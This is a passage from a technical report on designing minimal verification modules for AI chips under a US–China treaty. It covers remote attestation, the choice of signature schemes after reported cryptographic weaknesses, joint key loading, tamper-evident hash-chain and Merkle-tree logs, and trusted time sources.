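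The third piece of logic takes about 57,000 GE and is harder to justify in a verification module. To resist side-channel attacks, the chip splits each secret number into two random-looking parts and computes with them separately. ML-DSA alternates between two ways of splitting, and converting from one to the other is slow. In an experiment with a smaller variant of ML-DSA, protection in software alone raised the time for a signature from 4.5 million to 107 million clock cycles, or from 45 milliseconds to slightly more than a second at Earl Grey's 100 megahertz. lowRISC's conversion circuit makes the protected signature about 80 times faster. lowRISC considers the circuit worth its area, even though OpenTitan has no strict deadline for producing signatures. A verification module that signs one report a day could leave the circuit out and take about a second per signature.

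How large the growth looks depends heavily on what is counted. lowRISC's additions equal 99% of the old OTBN with its memory, but about 11% of the estimated 5.5 million GE for a whole chip. Abdulrahman and colleagues tested earlier extensions without the conversion circuit and left memory out of the comparison. Their compact version enlarged OTBN's logic by 12% and the whole chip's by 2%. Their faster version doubled OTBN's logic and enlarged the chip's by 13%.

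Post-quantum cryptography explains only part of the difference between the two generations:

| Memory | First Earl Grey | Second Earl Grey |
|---|---|---|
| Main working memory | 128 KiB | 128 KiB |
| Secondary working memory | None | 64 KiB |
| Memory that keeps data during sleep | 4 KiB | 8 KiB |
| OTBN data memory | 4 KiB | 32 KiB |
| OTBN instruction memory | 8 KiB | 16 KiB |
| CHERIoT tags | None | 38 KiB |
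| Startup ROM | 32 KiB | 192 KiB |
| Firmware storage | 1 MiB of flash | 2 MiB of resistive memory |

Memory, excluding ROM, firmware storage and the processor's cache, roughly doubles from 144 to 286 KiB. OTBN accounts for 36 KiB of the increase. Another 38 KiB is for CHERIoT, an instruction set that marks which pointers a program may use, so that a faulty program cannot access memory it isn't permitted to use. CHERIoT is also a security feature, and it takes slightly more memory than the post-quantum change. The new chip also has faster connections to other devices.

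Neither datasheet gives a gate count or an area, and there appears to be no public figure for the growth of the whole chip. In *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC*, lowRISC expects the second generation to have a similar die size because of a new manufacturing process and more compact code and circuits. Even with little change in die area, inspectors would have about twice as much working memory, six times as much startup ROM, and new logic to examine.

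## The smallest cryptographic core that can attest

Once designers remove the parts of OpenTitan that attestation does not need, the module's size depends mostly on the cryptographic algorithm. Choosing an algorithm became harder in late 2026, when AI companies reported weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose Washington wants to confirm that a module in a Chinese data centre is genuine and still has the agreed firmware. It first sends a nonce, which the module must mix into its answer to prevent replay. Washington picks the nonce on its own equipment, so the module needs no clock or random number source to show its answer is fresh.

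The other contents of an attestation request can also put the prover at risk. *SMART*, by El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues, describes an attestation design for very small processors in which the verifier also names the first and last memory address to measure. A verifier who shares the module's key could request a measurement of just two bytes, compute the answer for all 65,536 possible values, and see which one matches. By repeating this, it could read the whole memory.

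De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, consider it vital to authenticate requests that can name arbitrary addresses. Authentication blocks requests from strangers, but the prover of a treaty module mainly fears the verifier. Fixing the addresses in the circuit protects the prover from both. Authentication also adds state to the module. In the scheme that *Privacy-from-Birth* (2022) describes, a device accepts a challenge only if it is greater than the last one it accepted, so the device must store that last value where nobody can reset it.

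Next, the module measures its own state by hashing its firmware and settings. The circuit or code that does this must be inside the trusted base and impossible to change. If the ordinary firmware measured itself, an altered version could hash a clean copy and report that hash. The memory must also stay unchanged during the measurement. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues point out that TrustLite, an earlier design, is vulnerable to malware that moves around in memory to avoid being measured.

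A plain hash is not enough, as El Defrawy and colleagues explain, because anyone can compute it, including the malware. The module therefore needs a secret key. SMART uses HMAC, a standard way to combine a key with a hash function. For a key *K* and a message *m*,

HMAC(*K*, *m*) = *H*(*K*₂ ‖ *H*(*K*₁ ‖ *m*))

where *H* is the hash function, ‖ joins two strings, and *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the key combined with two fixed patterns. The message includes the nonce and the measured memory. If any other code can read the key even briefly, the prover can copy it and impersonate the module.

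Washington does the final check on its own equipment. With a shared key, it computes the expected answer and compares it with the one it received. With a signature, it verifies the answer using the module's public key. It must know the hash of the agreed firmware and already have the right key. If it accepted a key from the prover without further evidence, the prover could pass the check with a simulated module.

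### What cannot be removed

An attesting module needs a secret bound to the device, a hash function or cipher, a way to protect the secret from other code, and fresh challenges (nonces). SMART has four hardware parts: read-only memory (ROM) for the attestation code, storage for the key, access controls, and a reset that erases memory after an error. El Defrawy and colleagues argue that these four parts are necessary and sufficient for a small processor. SMART needs no separate part to generate the challenges because they come from outside the device.

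Most of SMART's hardware exists because the attestation code shares a processor with untrusted programs. A module could instead have a separate hash circuit, with the key wired only to that circuit. It would then need neither ROM code nor rules about which program may read the key. The smallest core may therefore have no processor. It would have no firmware to measure, so it would authenticate just the nonce together with its counters and settings.

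### SMART, VRASED and DICE

In SMART, the hardware releases the key only while the processor is running instructions from the attestation ROM. The processor must enter the ROM at its first instruction and leave at its last, so an attacker cannot jump into the middle and skip the step that erases traces of the key. Any violation resets the processor. El Defrawy and colleagues checked the ROM code, about 500 lines of C, with tools that look for leaks and memory errors, but did not formally prove the design secure.

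VRASED, designed by De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, has a similar structure and is formally verified. Its hardware consists of small state machines that each enforce one rule. The team used a model checker to confirm that each machine obeys its rule in every state it can reach. The ROM code uses an HMAC implementation that other researchers had already proved correct. The team then proved that the rules together keep the key secret and make the answer impossible to forge. According to *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019), the hardware has to watch only seven of the processor's signals.

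The VRASED paper exposed a flaw in SMART. SMART's attestation code begins by disabling interrupts, which are signals that make a processor drop its current task and run other code. The design assumed that this takes effect instantly, but there is a short gap during which an interrupt could let other code reach the key. An experienced team missed this in a design chosen for its simplicity, which is a good reason to ask for proofs of even tiny cores.

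Like the seL4 proofs, VRASED's proof assumes that the processor works correctly, and it also relies on the compiler. For example, it assumes that the program counter always holds the address of the current instruction, which a hardware trojan could change. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, as do El Defrawy and colleagues. This exclusion may be reasonable for a sensor in a locked factory, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* considers attackers of AI chips up to and including states, so a treaty module would need a protective enclosure around even the smallest core.

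DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) is an industry standard from the Trusted Computing Group. It needs a secret that only the startup code can read and a lock that hides this secret until the next restart. Before starting the firmware, the startup code computes

firmware secret = *F*(device secret, *H*(firmware))

where *F* is a one-way function such as HMAC. The firmware receives only the result and derives its own keys from it. Altered firmware gets a different secret and so cannot sign as the approved version. The measurement has to cover more than code: Google's *Open Profile for DICE* recommends that the inputs represent every property of the program that affects security, which would include a setting that turns debugging on.

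In *DICE*, Tao, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) implemented the standard and proved that their code is correct, free of memory errors and resistant to attacks that use timing or the processor's cache. Verifying the code had little or no effect on its size or startup time.

DICE probably needs the least special hardware of the three, but it measures firmware only at startup. An attacker who takes over the firmware later can still use DICE's keys. The US government could require a restart before every attestation, but the module would then have to preserve its counts through it. Some designs outside this group use more special hardware than these three, and others use less. *CASU* (2022) compares VRASED with SANCUS, which does everything in hardware at a significant cost, and with SIMPLE, which needs no new hardware but protects only against remote attacks.

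### Shared keys and public-key signatures

| Method | Who can check the answer | Main cost inside the module |
|---|---|---|
| HMAC with a shared key | Anyone who holds the secret key | A hash circuit |
| Elliptic-curve signature | Anyone | Arithmetic on large numbers |
| ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature | Anyone | Tens of kilobytes of working memory |
| Hash-based signature with one-time keys | Anyone | A hash circuit and a monotonic counter |
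| SLH-DSA, a hash-based signature without a counter | Anyone | A hash circuit and much more computation |

HMAC is the smallest choice. With the common hash function SHA-256, the circuit mainly has to hold a 32-byte running value and a 64-byte block of data. El Defrawy and colleagues chose HMAC for its small size, though they note that public-key cryptography would make keys easier to manage.

A shared key is worse than inconvenient for a treaty, because Washington would hold the same secret as the module and could forge a report showing a violation. No third country could tell whether Washington or the module had produced it. Beijing must not have the key, so it could not check the module's answers. A module with a trojan could leak a complete encryption key in one report by sending 32 bytes of stolen data in place of an HMAC, and both would look random to Beijing.

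VRASED suggests a partial remedy. It derives a one-time key from the master key and the challenge, and uses that key to compute the answer. Washington could give Beijing the one-time key for an old challenge, and Beijing could then recompute the answer to check whether the module had sent anything else. But Beijing would learn of a leak only afterwards, and Washington could still forge reports.

A public-key signature solves both problems if nobody outside the module knows the private key, but it takes more circuitry or more time. With lowRISC's post-quantum additions, OpenTitan's signature engine takes up about 1.2 million GE, about seventy times the size of the smallest Ibex processor. A module that signs rarely could run the signature software on such a processor and omit most of the engine's logic, but it would still need the memory. lowRISC's protected version of ML-DSA needs 32 KiB,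 which would take up about 500,000 GE by lowRISC's estimate of data memory area, or about thirty times the size of the smallest Ibex processor.

### Signatures made only of hashes

Hash-based signatures avoid most of this overhead. In the simplest version, which Leslie Lamport published in 1979, the module makes two secret strings for each of the 256 bits of a message's hash and publishes the hash of every string. To sign, it reveals the first string of each pair if the corresponding bit of the message's hash is 0 and the second if it is 1. A verifier hashes the revealed strings and compares the results with the published values. The signature takes 8 kilobytes, and the module can compute all 512 secrets from one short seed when it needs them.

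Each set of secrets can safely sign only one message. If the module signed five different reports with the same set, it would reveal both strings in all but about 16 of the 256 pairs. A forger would then need a false report whose hash had the right bits in those 16 places, and could expect to find one after about 65,000 tries.

A hash tree combines many one-time keys into a single public key. A tree with 20 levels has about a million keys, enough for one report an hour for 119 years. The weak point is that the module has to keep track of which keys it has used, and a prover who could restore an old copy of its memory could make it use a key again. The trusted base therefore needs a monotonic counter, which the module has to increment before it releases each signature. If the power fails between these two steps, the module harmlessly wastes one key.

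This kind of signature also gives the prover some protection. In the simple version, each report has in practice only one valid signature for a given key, because no other strings would match the published hashes. Beijing can check that the signature is valid and that the module used the next key in order, which leaves the module no way to hide stolen data in the signature. Standard versions mix in a random value, and the module could hide data there unless the treaty fixed how to choose it.

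SLH-DSA, another of NIST's post-quantum standards, needs no counter. Its signatures are larger, from about 8 to 50 kilobytes, and the module must compute many more hashes for each one. For a module that reports once a day, slow signing may be easier to accept than a counter that must never decrease.

### Random numbers

Some signature schemes need a new random number every time they sign. The common elliptic-curve scheme ECDSA computes

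*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*

where *h* is the message's hash, *d* the private key, *k* the random number and *r* a public value computed from *k*. All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. If the module uses the same *k* for two messages, an attacker can subtract one equation from the other to find *k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂), and then work out *d*.

Becker and colleagues showed with a dopant trojan that testing a random number source's output cannot establish that the source is sound. Inspectors would have to examine the analog circuit and everything between it and the key.

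It is easier to design the module so that it doesn't need a random number generator. The verifier supplies the nonce, and HMAC uses no random numbers. ECDSA and ML-DSA can use a random number for each signature, but both have versions that compute this number from the key and the message. A prover cannot tell from outside whether the module follows that method. The only random value the module then needs is its original key, which the two states could load from outside.

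### Choosing an algorithm for a treaty

Anyone who breaks the signature algorithm can compute a module's private key from its public key, and the enclosure and years of inspection would no longer matter. The two states therefore have to agree on an algorithm, and each has to consider what the other might secretly know about it.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, but they had reported the weaknesses to the US government. They consider the findings no immediate threat to the public, but are moving up the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

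This complicates any agreement between the United States and China. American officials know about weaknesses that Chinese officials may not, and China cannot tell which algorithms are affected. China would therefore have good reason to reject American reports signed with ECDSA or another older public-key algorithm, even if that algorithm turned out to be sound. The United States has a similar worry because, according to the joint statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

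The US government wants organisations to adopt post-quantum standards faster, and eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, support this in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. An executive order moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030. Modules built into AI chips might not become common until the early or middle 2030s, so designing one now around an older signature scheme would make little sense.

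Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Separate research concerns the mathematics behind two of those standards, ML-DSA and ML-KEM, which depend on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, examines a new quantum attack that exploits the extra structure in these lattices. Against the smallest versions of both standards, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, which makes it useless in practice and much slower than older attacks.

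The result matters because enlarging the lattices in a certain way would raise security against the new attack much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, but does not know whether they will make the standards easier to break. It still recommends moving to the standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. Newer schemes can fail faster. For example, in July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature that was not yet in use.

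### Whether a fixed circuit can survive a broken algorithm

A circuit that can compute only one kind of signature becomes useless for new reports once somebody breaks that signature. Old reports keep their value if the verifier received them before the break and stored them safely, since a forger cannot change the verifier's copy. Encrypted secrets are more vulnerable because an adversary can copy the encrypted data now and decrypt it after a break. NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, warns that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose.

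The NSA also warns that the algorithms in hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update, and that owners may have to replace the hardware. It recommends leaving spare processing power and memory for future algorithms. CIRG likewise calls for systems that let operators quickly replace one scheme with another. For a verification module, this advice conflicts with keeping the trusted base minimal, because a replaceable algorithm needs a processor, memory for firmware and a way to authorise updates. The update check also needs its own signature, and an attacker who breaks it can install any firmware.

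CIRG also encourages combining schemes based on different mathematics. A module could sign each report with two such schemes, and the verifier would accept it only if both signatures were valid, so a forger would have to break both. Each state could choose one of the two schemes and rely on that one. The prover gains less, because a trojan in either signature circuit could leak the prover's secrets.

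For a fixed circuit, a hash-based signature seems the best choice. The module needs a hash function anyway to measure its state and make commitments, so the signature adds no new mathematical assumption. Known quantum attacks reduce the work of searching for a 256-bit secret from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2¹²⁸, which is still far too many to be feasible. If the hash function were broken, the parties would have to replace the modules, which would be easier with a plug-in module than with one on the AI chip's die.

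### Who loads the key

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists six assumptions that today's protected processors rely on, including that the manufacturer never learned the root key and that nobody with physical access can extract it cheaply. If a Chinese factory loaded the keys and kept copies, China, as the prover, could forge reports from every module in the country. If an American factory loaded them, China would have to worry about forged evidence against it.

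SMART leaves open how the module gets its key. El Defrawy and colleagues mention that the factory could fix the key permanently, or that an authorised party could load a new one later without being able to read the old one. A module could also generate its own key, but then both states would have to trust its random number source. Bellemare adds that such a key must stay in permanent storage such as fuses, which an attacker might read with a microscope. He would prefer to derive the key from tiny manufacturing differences each time the chip starts.

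The two states could instead load the key together, much as Cankaya and colleagues combine random numbers from both parties. Beijing enters a random number *a* and Washington enters *b*, each keeping its number secret from the other. The module computes *H*(*a* ‖ *b*), uses the result as the seed for its private key, and outputs the public key for both to record. Neither state can work out the private key alone.

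A trojan could ignore both numbers and use a key that the factory knows. To catch this, the inspectors could choose some modules after the public keys were on record, reveal both numbers for those modules, and recompute the keys. If 1% of the modules had such a trojan, testing 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one. The parties would have to discard the tested modules or load them with new numbers. At one minute per module, ten teams would need about 21 eight-hour days to load 100,000 modules.

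### What the AI chip did

A correct answer shows Washington that a device with the right key measured the agreed firmware, but not that the firmware ran as intended. SMART can start the measured code immediately, with interrupts still disabled, so that nothing can replace it between measurement and execution. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* extends VRASED so that a device can also prove that it ran a particular piece of code.

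Both cover the processor that does the attesting. The AI chip is a separate device, which the module can monitor only through the wires or sensors that connect them. The prover could attach a genuine module to an idle chip and train its model on other chips, or it could feed a false signal into the wire that carries data on the chip's activity. In either case, the agreed firmware would count too few operations and sign the total with a valid key.

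## Keeping logs in untrusted storage

A signed monthly total doesn't show which jobs went into it, and Washington will want to know that if it doubts the figure. Designers therefore also want the module to keep a log with an entry for every job, restart or change of settings. At one 100-byte entry per second, the log would grow by about 3 gigabytes a year. Storing that much in ordinary on-chip memory would take some 150 billion transistors, roughly ten times as many as a whole phone chip has. The prover's disks could hold the same log for almost nothing, but the verifier would need a way to tell if the prover had changed it.

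### A chain of hashes

For each new entry, the module computes a hash of the entry together with the previous hash:

*h*(*n*) = *H*(*h*(*n* − 1), entry *n*)

The module sends the entry to the prover's disk, keeps *h*(*n*) and erases *h*(*n* − 1). The hashes form a chain, and the latest one is called the log head. If an earlier entry is changed, the log no longer matches the head. With SHA-256, the head takes up 32 bytes however long the log is, and an 8-byte count of the entries brings the total to 40 bytes. Ordinary servers can manage with similar amounts. The logging system in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), for example, needs 48 bytes of secret material per processor core. The module already has a hash circuit for attestation.

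A toy hash shows how the chain works. Let *H* multiply the previous hash by 31, add the entry, and take the remainder after division by 997. The chain starts at 1, and the module logs three jobs of 40, 900 and 60 chip-hours. The first hash is 31 × 1 + 40 = 71. For the second, 31 × 71 + 900 = 3,101, which leaves a remainder of 110. For the third, 31 × 110 + 60 = 3,470, which leaves 479. The module keeps 479. Suppose the 900-hour job broke the treaty and the prover wants to hide it.

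| What the prover does | Entries on the disk | Hashes | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40, 900, 60 | 71, 110, 479 | 479 |
| Alters the second entry | 40, 90, 60 | 71, 297, 294 | 294 |
| Deletes the second entry | 40, 60 | 71, 267 | 267 |
| Swaps the last two entries | 40, 60, 900 | 71, 267, 204 | 204 |

Inspectors repeat the calculation on the log they receive and compare the result with the module's head. All three forgeries fail this check. But the toy function is too weak for real use, because a prover who changed the second entry to 90 and the third to 245 would get 479 again. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

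### Cutting off the newest entries

An inspector who has only an old head cannot tell where the log should end. The prover can therefore carry out a truncation attack, removing the newest entries and leaving a chain that is still valid.

The inspector can detect whether a log's latest entries have been removed by asking the module for its current head. *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) describes a trusted module with a command for this. The inspector sends a nonce, and the module returns a signed statement containing the nonce, the last entry and a hash of everything up to that entry. A log that is missing its latest entries will not match the statement.

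The module can also send out signed heads on a schedule. Once Washington has Monday's head, the prover can't rewrite Monday's entries undetected, even by breaking into the module on Tuesday. The interval between heads therefore limits how much of the existing log a compromised module can falsify. Daily heads from 100,000 modules, each with an 8-kilobyte hash-based signature, would total about 0.8 gigabytes a day.

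In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, Schneier and Kelsey (1999) wanted to protect the old log entries on a machine that can report only rarely, even after an attacker captures it. Their conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the example of an electronic wallet that occasionally contacts a bank. The wallet authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. A thief who opens the wallet finds the current key but cannot reverse the hash to recover earlier keys. To expose truncation, the wallet registers the start of the log with the bank, ends the log with a closing entry, and then deletes the key.

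The bank knows the first key and can compute all the others from it, so in a treaty this method would have the same drawback as a shared attestation key. A treaty module would need signatures instead, and frequent signed heads would protect the old entries.

### Restoring an old state

A module that keeps its log head in ordinary memory loses it when the power fails. The module could save an authenticated copy of its state on the prover's disk, but then the prover would choose which copy the module gets back. In a rollback attack, the prover could run a forbidden job, cut the power, and supply a copy saved before the job. The module would then continue from the old head as if the job had never happened.

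The module can detect outdated copies of its state with a monotonic counter, like the one that hash-based signatures need. The counter is kept in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. The module raises the counter whenever it saves its state and includes the new value in the copy. After a restart, it accepts only the copy whose number matches the counter, so if the counter is at 57, it rejects copy 41. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar defence for firmware, in which a device compares the firmware's version number with a value in secure memory.

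Entries made between the last save and the power cut are still at risk. The module could save after every entry, but non-volatile memory is slow and flash memory wears out. At one write per second, a cell that survives 100,000 writes would last little more than a day, unless the module spread the writes over many cells. Saving once a minute would reduce the delay and wear, and the module could also count restarts. The verifier would then know that each restart may hide up to a minute of activity, and a prover with hundreds of power cuts a month would have to explain them.

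### Showing different logs to different verifiers

A prover could also give the US government a log that includes a job and give an international agency one that omits it. Both logs would be valid chains. Chun and colleagues describe the same attack on a file server with two users. The server hides the first user's latest change from the second user, who then makes another change. From then on the two users have different histories, and neither can detect this until they compare records.

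A module with a counter prevents this by never signing two different heads with the same number. The verifiers don't need to talk to each other, but they all have to trust the module.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a method that needs no trusted hardware. Verifiers exchange the heads they receive, or the log's operator publishes each head, for instance in a newspaper. This adds nothing to the module and still works if the prover has broken into the module. It requires at least one honest verifier, and the operator must never know in advance that a particular head will go unchecked. In a treaty between two states, however, each module may have only one verifier, who has nobody to compare heads with.

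Schneier and Kelsey suggest another check, in which machines record one another's latest hashes. If the modules in a data centre did this every hour, a prover who wanted to roll one back would also have to roll back the modules that had recorded its hashes. But the modules would need connections to one another, which inspectors would also have to examine.

### How little the module has to store

Chun and colleagues kept the recent part of each log inside the trusted module. Two years later, *TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) showed that the module needs only a counter and a key. To add an entry, the computer gives the module the entry's hash and a new counter value. The module signs both, along with the old value, and never signs a new entry for a value it has passed. The signature fixes the entry's place in the log, so the computer can keep the log and its signatures on an ordinary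 disk.

The device still needs the counter itself. A device with fewer than log₂(*n*) bits of memory has fewer than *n* possible states, so if it signs *n* messages, it must be in the same state for two of them. When it signs the second, it has no record of having signed the first, and a cheater can get two conflicting signatures. This minimum is small, since 30 bits can number a billion entries.

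Levin and colleagues also dealt with power cuts that happen after the counter has advanced but before the computer has saved the signature. The missing number would look like a hidden entry, so their device keeps its most recent signatures, perhaps ten of them, for the computer to collect after a restart.

In tests on the same model of smart card, adding an entry took 188 milliseconds with TrInc and 552 with the older design. Reading an entry took 0.012 milliseconds with TrInc instead of 304, because the computer could read its own disk without using the card. Even with TrInc, the card could add only about five entries per second.

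Signing each entry is slow even on faster machines. Chun and colleagues ran their module as software on a group of servers and measured how long it took to compile a small program stored there. Compiling took 28.4 seconds without the module, 29.5 seconds when the module authenticated its statements with shared keys, and 61.9 seconds when it used public-key signatures. A treaty module could avoid most of this delay by hashing every entry but signing only the heads.

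Chun and colleagues list five ways to build their module. Three depend on software isolation inside the owner's computer, which protects an honest owner from hackers but does not stop an owner who wants to cheat. A treaty has to be designed for such owners, so it needs one of the other two options, a separate service run by a trusted party or dedicated hardware.

Newer systems use the same counter in other places. *TNIC* (2025) puts it on a network card, where a circuit attaches a unique counter value and an authentication code to every message sent. This would suit a verification module in the network card, but inspectors would also have to examine the card's networking circuits. *CVM-Store* (2026), which protects the stored data of cloud virtual machines, labels each log entry with its own counter value and the previous entry's value. No two logs share a value, so an attacker cannot splice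 an entry from one log into another. A module that kept separate logs for jobs and repairs would need a similar precaution.

### Checking one entry among a million

A chain is slow to check because an inspector confirming that one entry belongs to it needs the hashes of all the entries between that one and the head. Crosby and Wallach estimate that, in a log of 80 million events, these hashes total about 800 megabytes for a randomly chosen entry.

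A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The module hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. This last hash, the root, serves as the log head. Suppose a log has eight entries and an inspector wants to check the third. The prover supplies entry 3 and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8. The inspector hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and should arrive at the root. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so checking one entry in a log of 1,048,576 takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

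This requires slightly more memory in the module, which has to store the roots of the completed parts of the tree, up to about 20 hashes for a million entries. The module could keep these hashes on the prover's disk instead and check them against the current root whenever it adds an entry. That would reduce its memory to a few dozen bytes again, but the prover could then stop the log from growing by withholding the hashes.

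Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed about 3 kilobytes to prove that a random event was in a log of 80 million events. It could also prove in 1.2 to 2.5 kilobytes that a later head extended an earlier log without changing it. On one processor core, it recorded 1,750 events per second and spent 83% of its time on signatures. With signatures computed elsewhere, the rate rose to 10,500 events per second. The tree nearly doubled the storage needed, adding 13.6 gigabytes to the log's 14.0, but the prover can store both.

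Each node of the tree can also carry a summary of the entries below it. Crosby and Wallach give the example of a bank that records the largest transaction under each node. A treaty log could record the largest job. If inspectors asked for every job above 500 chip-hours, the prover would open only the branches whose maximum exceeded 500, and the inspectors could see that no closed branch contained such a job. These summaries could replace the sorted list of jobs and need neither a multiplier nor a secret random number, but they reveal the maximum of each closed branch.

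A proof also reveals the hash of a neighbouring entry. If that entry is only a job size, the verifier could find it by hashing possible sizes and comparing the results. Schneier and Kelsey encrypt each entry with a different key and compute the chain over the encrypted entries, so someone can check the chain without reading the entries. A treaty module could do the same and leave the prover to disclose keys for selected entries.

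### Whether the entries are true

The log head fixes the content and order of the module's entries. It does not show when they were written, which requires a clock, or whether they are true. Schneier and Kelsey note that an attacker who controls the logging machine can make it write anything from then on. Systems as recent as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a log for AI agents, have the same limit.

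An attacker can also alter log entries before they are protected. According to *HardLog*, which adds a dedicated logging device to a computer, existing systems often protect entries in batches, tens of seconds after the events. A verification module therefore has to hash its measurements before they pass through anything the prover controls.

Some entries, such as a model's name or a job's purpose, can only come from the prover. The module cannot check them, but recording them is still useful because the prover can't change its claims later. If the prover falsely declares a training run as weather forecasting and inspectors then re-execute part of the job, the false declaration is already in the log.

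### Rules for missing data

Cryptography cannot prevent a prover from destroying its own disks. Schneier and Kelsey note that preventing deletion takes write-once hardware, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. They mention that the astronomer Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this reason. However, a prover who owns the building can destroy the printouts too. The verifier can prove that entries are missing and can tell from the counter exactly how many, but cannot tell whether they were lost in a disk failure or destroyed on purpose.

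An agreement therefore has to specify how to treat missing data. If the penalty for losing a log is lighter than the penalty for the violation it records, a cheating prover will destroy the log. The safest rule is to treat missing entries as the worst they could have contained. For example, a lost week of records from 1,000 chips would count as 168,000 chip-hours of the most restricted work. This is harsh on an honest prover, but it gives the prover a strong reason to keep several copies. In the system that Cankaya proposes, however, confidential data never leave the monitored site, even in encrypted form, so a single fire could destroy every copy.

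The module can make the rule less harsh by including a running total of the work in every signed head. The total takes about 8 more bytes and remains available if the log is lost. The parties would then know the amount of work and would have to assume the worst only about what kind of work it was.

Allowing provers to lose a small share of log entries is risky. If the treaty allowed 0.1% of entries to be missing, a prover with a million could delete any 1,000, including the few that mattered. Random checks would rarely expose a single deletion, since an inspector who sampled 1,000 of the million entries would have a 0.1% chance of requesting the missing one. It would be better to limit the allowance to jobs below a certain size. Inspectors could check this limit using the maximum values in a Merkle tree.

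The parties also need a date after which the prover may delete old entries. Crosby and Wallach describe a way to delete entries while proving that the prover kept everything the rules require. In one test, deleting about 98% of the events let them discard 95% of the tree. The verifier has to finish any checks that depend on this data before the prover deletes it.

A module that stops sending heads may have failed, or the prover may have unplugged it. If 1% of 100,000 modules failed each year, about three would fail every day, so the treaty would need a routine for replacing them. It could require the prover to report a module within a day of its last head and switch off its chip until inspectors arrive. If the prover didn't report the gap, the treaty could count the chip as fully used throughout it.

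Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. He wants the parties to test the system first to learn which false alarms are common. He also wants them to agree in advance on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure than the last, that ends in a finding of error or malice. If a log has been destroyed, there may be nothing left to disclose, so the last step would need a default finding.

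## Where trusted time comes from

A rule that counts a lost week of records as a week of full use works only if the parties know how long the gap was. They cannot work this out from the log head, because it does not date the entries. A clock in the module could date them, but the prover controls the building and its power supply, so the parties would also have to trust that nobody had interfered with the clock. Some functions can avoid this problem because they need less than a full clock.

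### Four kinds of time

| Kind of time | Example of a question | Functions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Did the restart come before the job? | Logging, rejecting old firmware |
| Elapsed time | How long did the job run? | Counting chip-hours, licences that last a fixed period, timing location replies |
| Rate | How many operations did the chip do per second? | Comparing declared work with a chip's capacity |
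| Calendar time | Did the job run in March? | Monthly limits, rules that start on a fixed date |

Attestation doesn't require tracking order, elapsed time or calendar time, because a nonce shows that an answer is fresh. A hash chain or a monotonic counter can establish the order of events. Measuring elapsed time requires something that ticks steadily, and measuring a rate in operations per second also requires ticks of known length. Calendar time also requires a starting point from outside the device.

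*SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), a survey of clock security, sorts attacks into three types: moving a clock forward or back, making it run fast or slow, and making it less precise. A wrong speed is especially harmful over long periods because the error keeps growing. A clock that runs 1% slow loses more than seven hours in a month.

### Cycle counters

A cycle counter adds one at every tick of a chip's clock signal. A 64-bit counter would probably take well under 1,000 GE, and at 1 gigahertz it could run for 584 years before returning to zero. But it starts from zero whenever the power comes on, and it can't measure how long the power was off.

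*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes using such a counter to limit how long a chip can run on one licence. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or 11.6 days at 1 gigahertz. Petrie chose cycles because they come close to usage time and every AI chip can count them. Halving the chip's speed makes the licence last twice as long without allowing any more cycles, so the counter is a reasonable measure of use but a poor measure of elapsed time.

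Many processors let software lower the clock frequency to save energy, which makes the clock's speed easy to change. Petrie suggests comparing several of the chip's clocks and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree. This helps only if the clocks have separate oscillators, since clocks that share a crystal all slow down with it.

### Real-time clocks

A real-time clock keeps running when the main power is off. Using one expands the trusted base to include an oscillator, a battery and a way to set the date. Anyone who can set the date can make an expired licence valid again, so the parties would have to set the clock together or require both of their signatures to change it.

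Petrie and Aarne want their guarantee processor, the on-device processor that checks rules, to have a reliable real-time clock. An enclosure that responds to tampering may already contain a battery to keep its sensors running, and the clock could share it. An enclosure that only shows evidence of tampering probably needs no battery, so adding the clock would mean adding one. Replacing a dead battery might also mean opening the enclosure.

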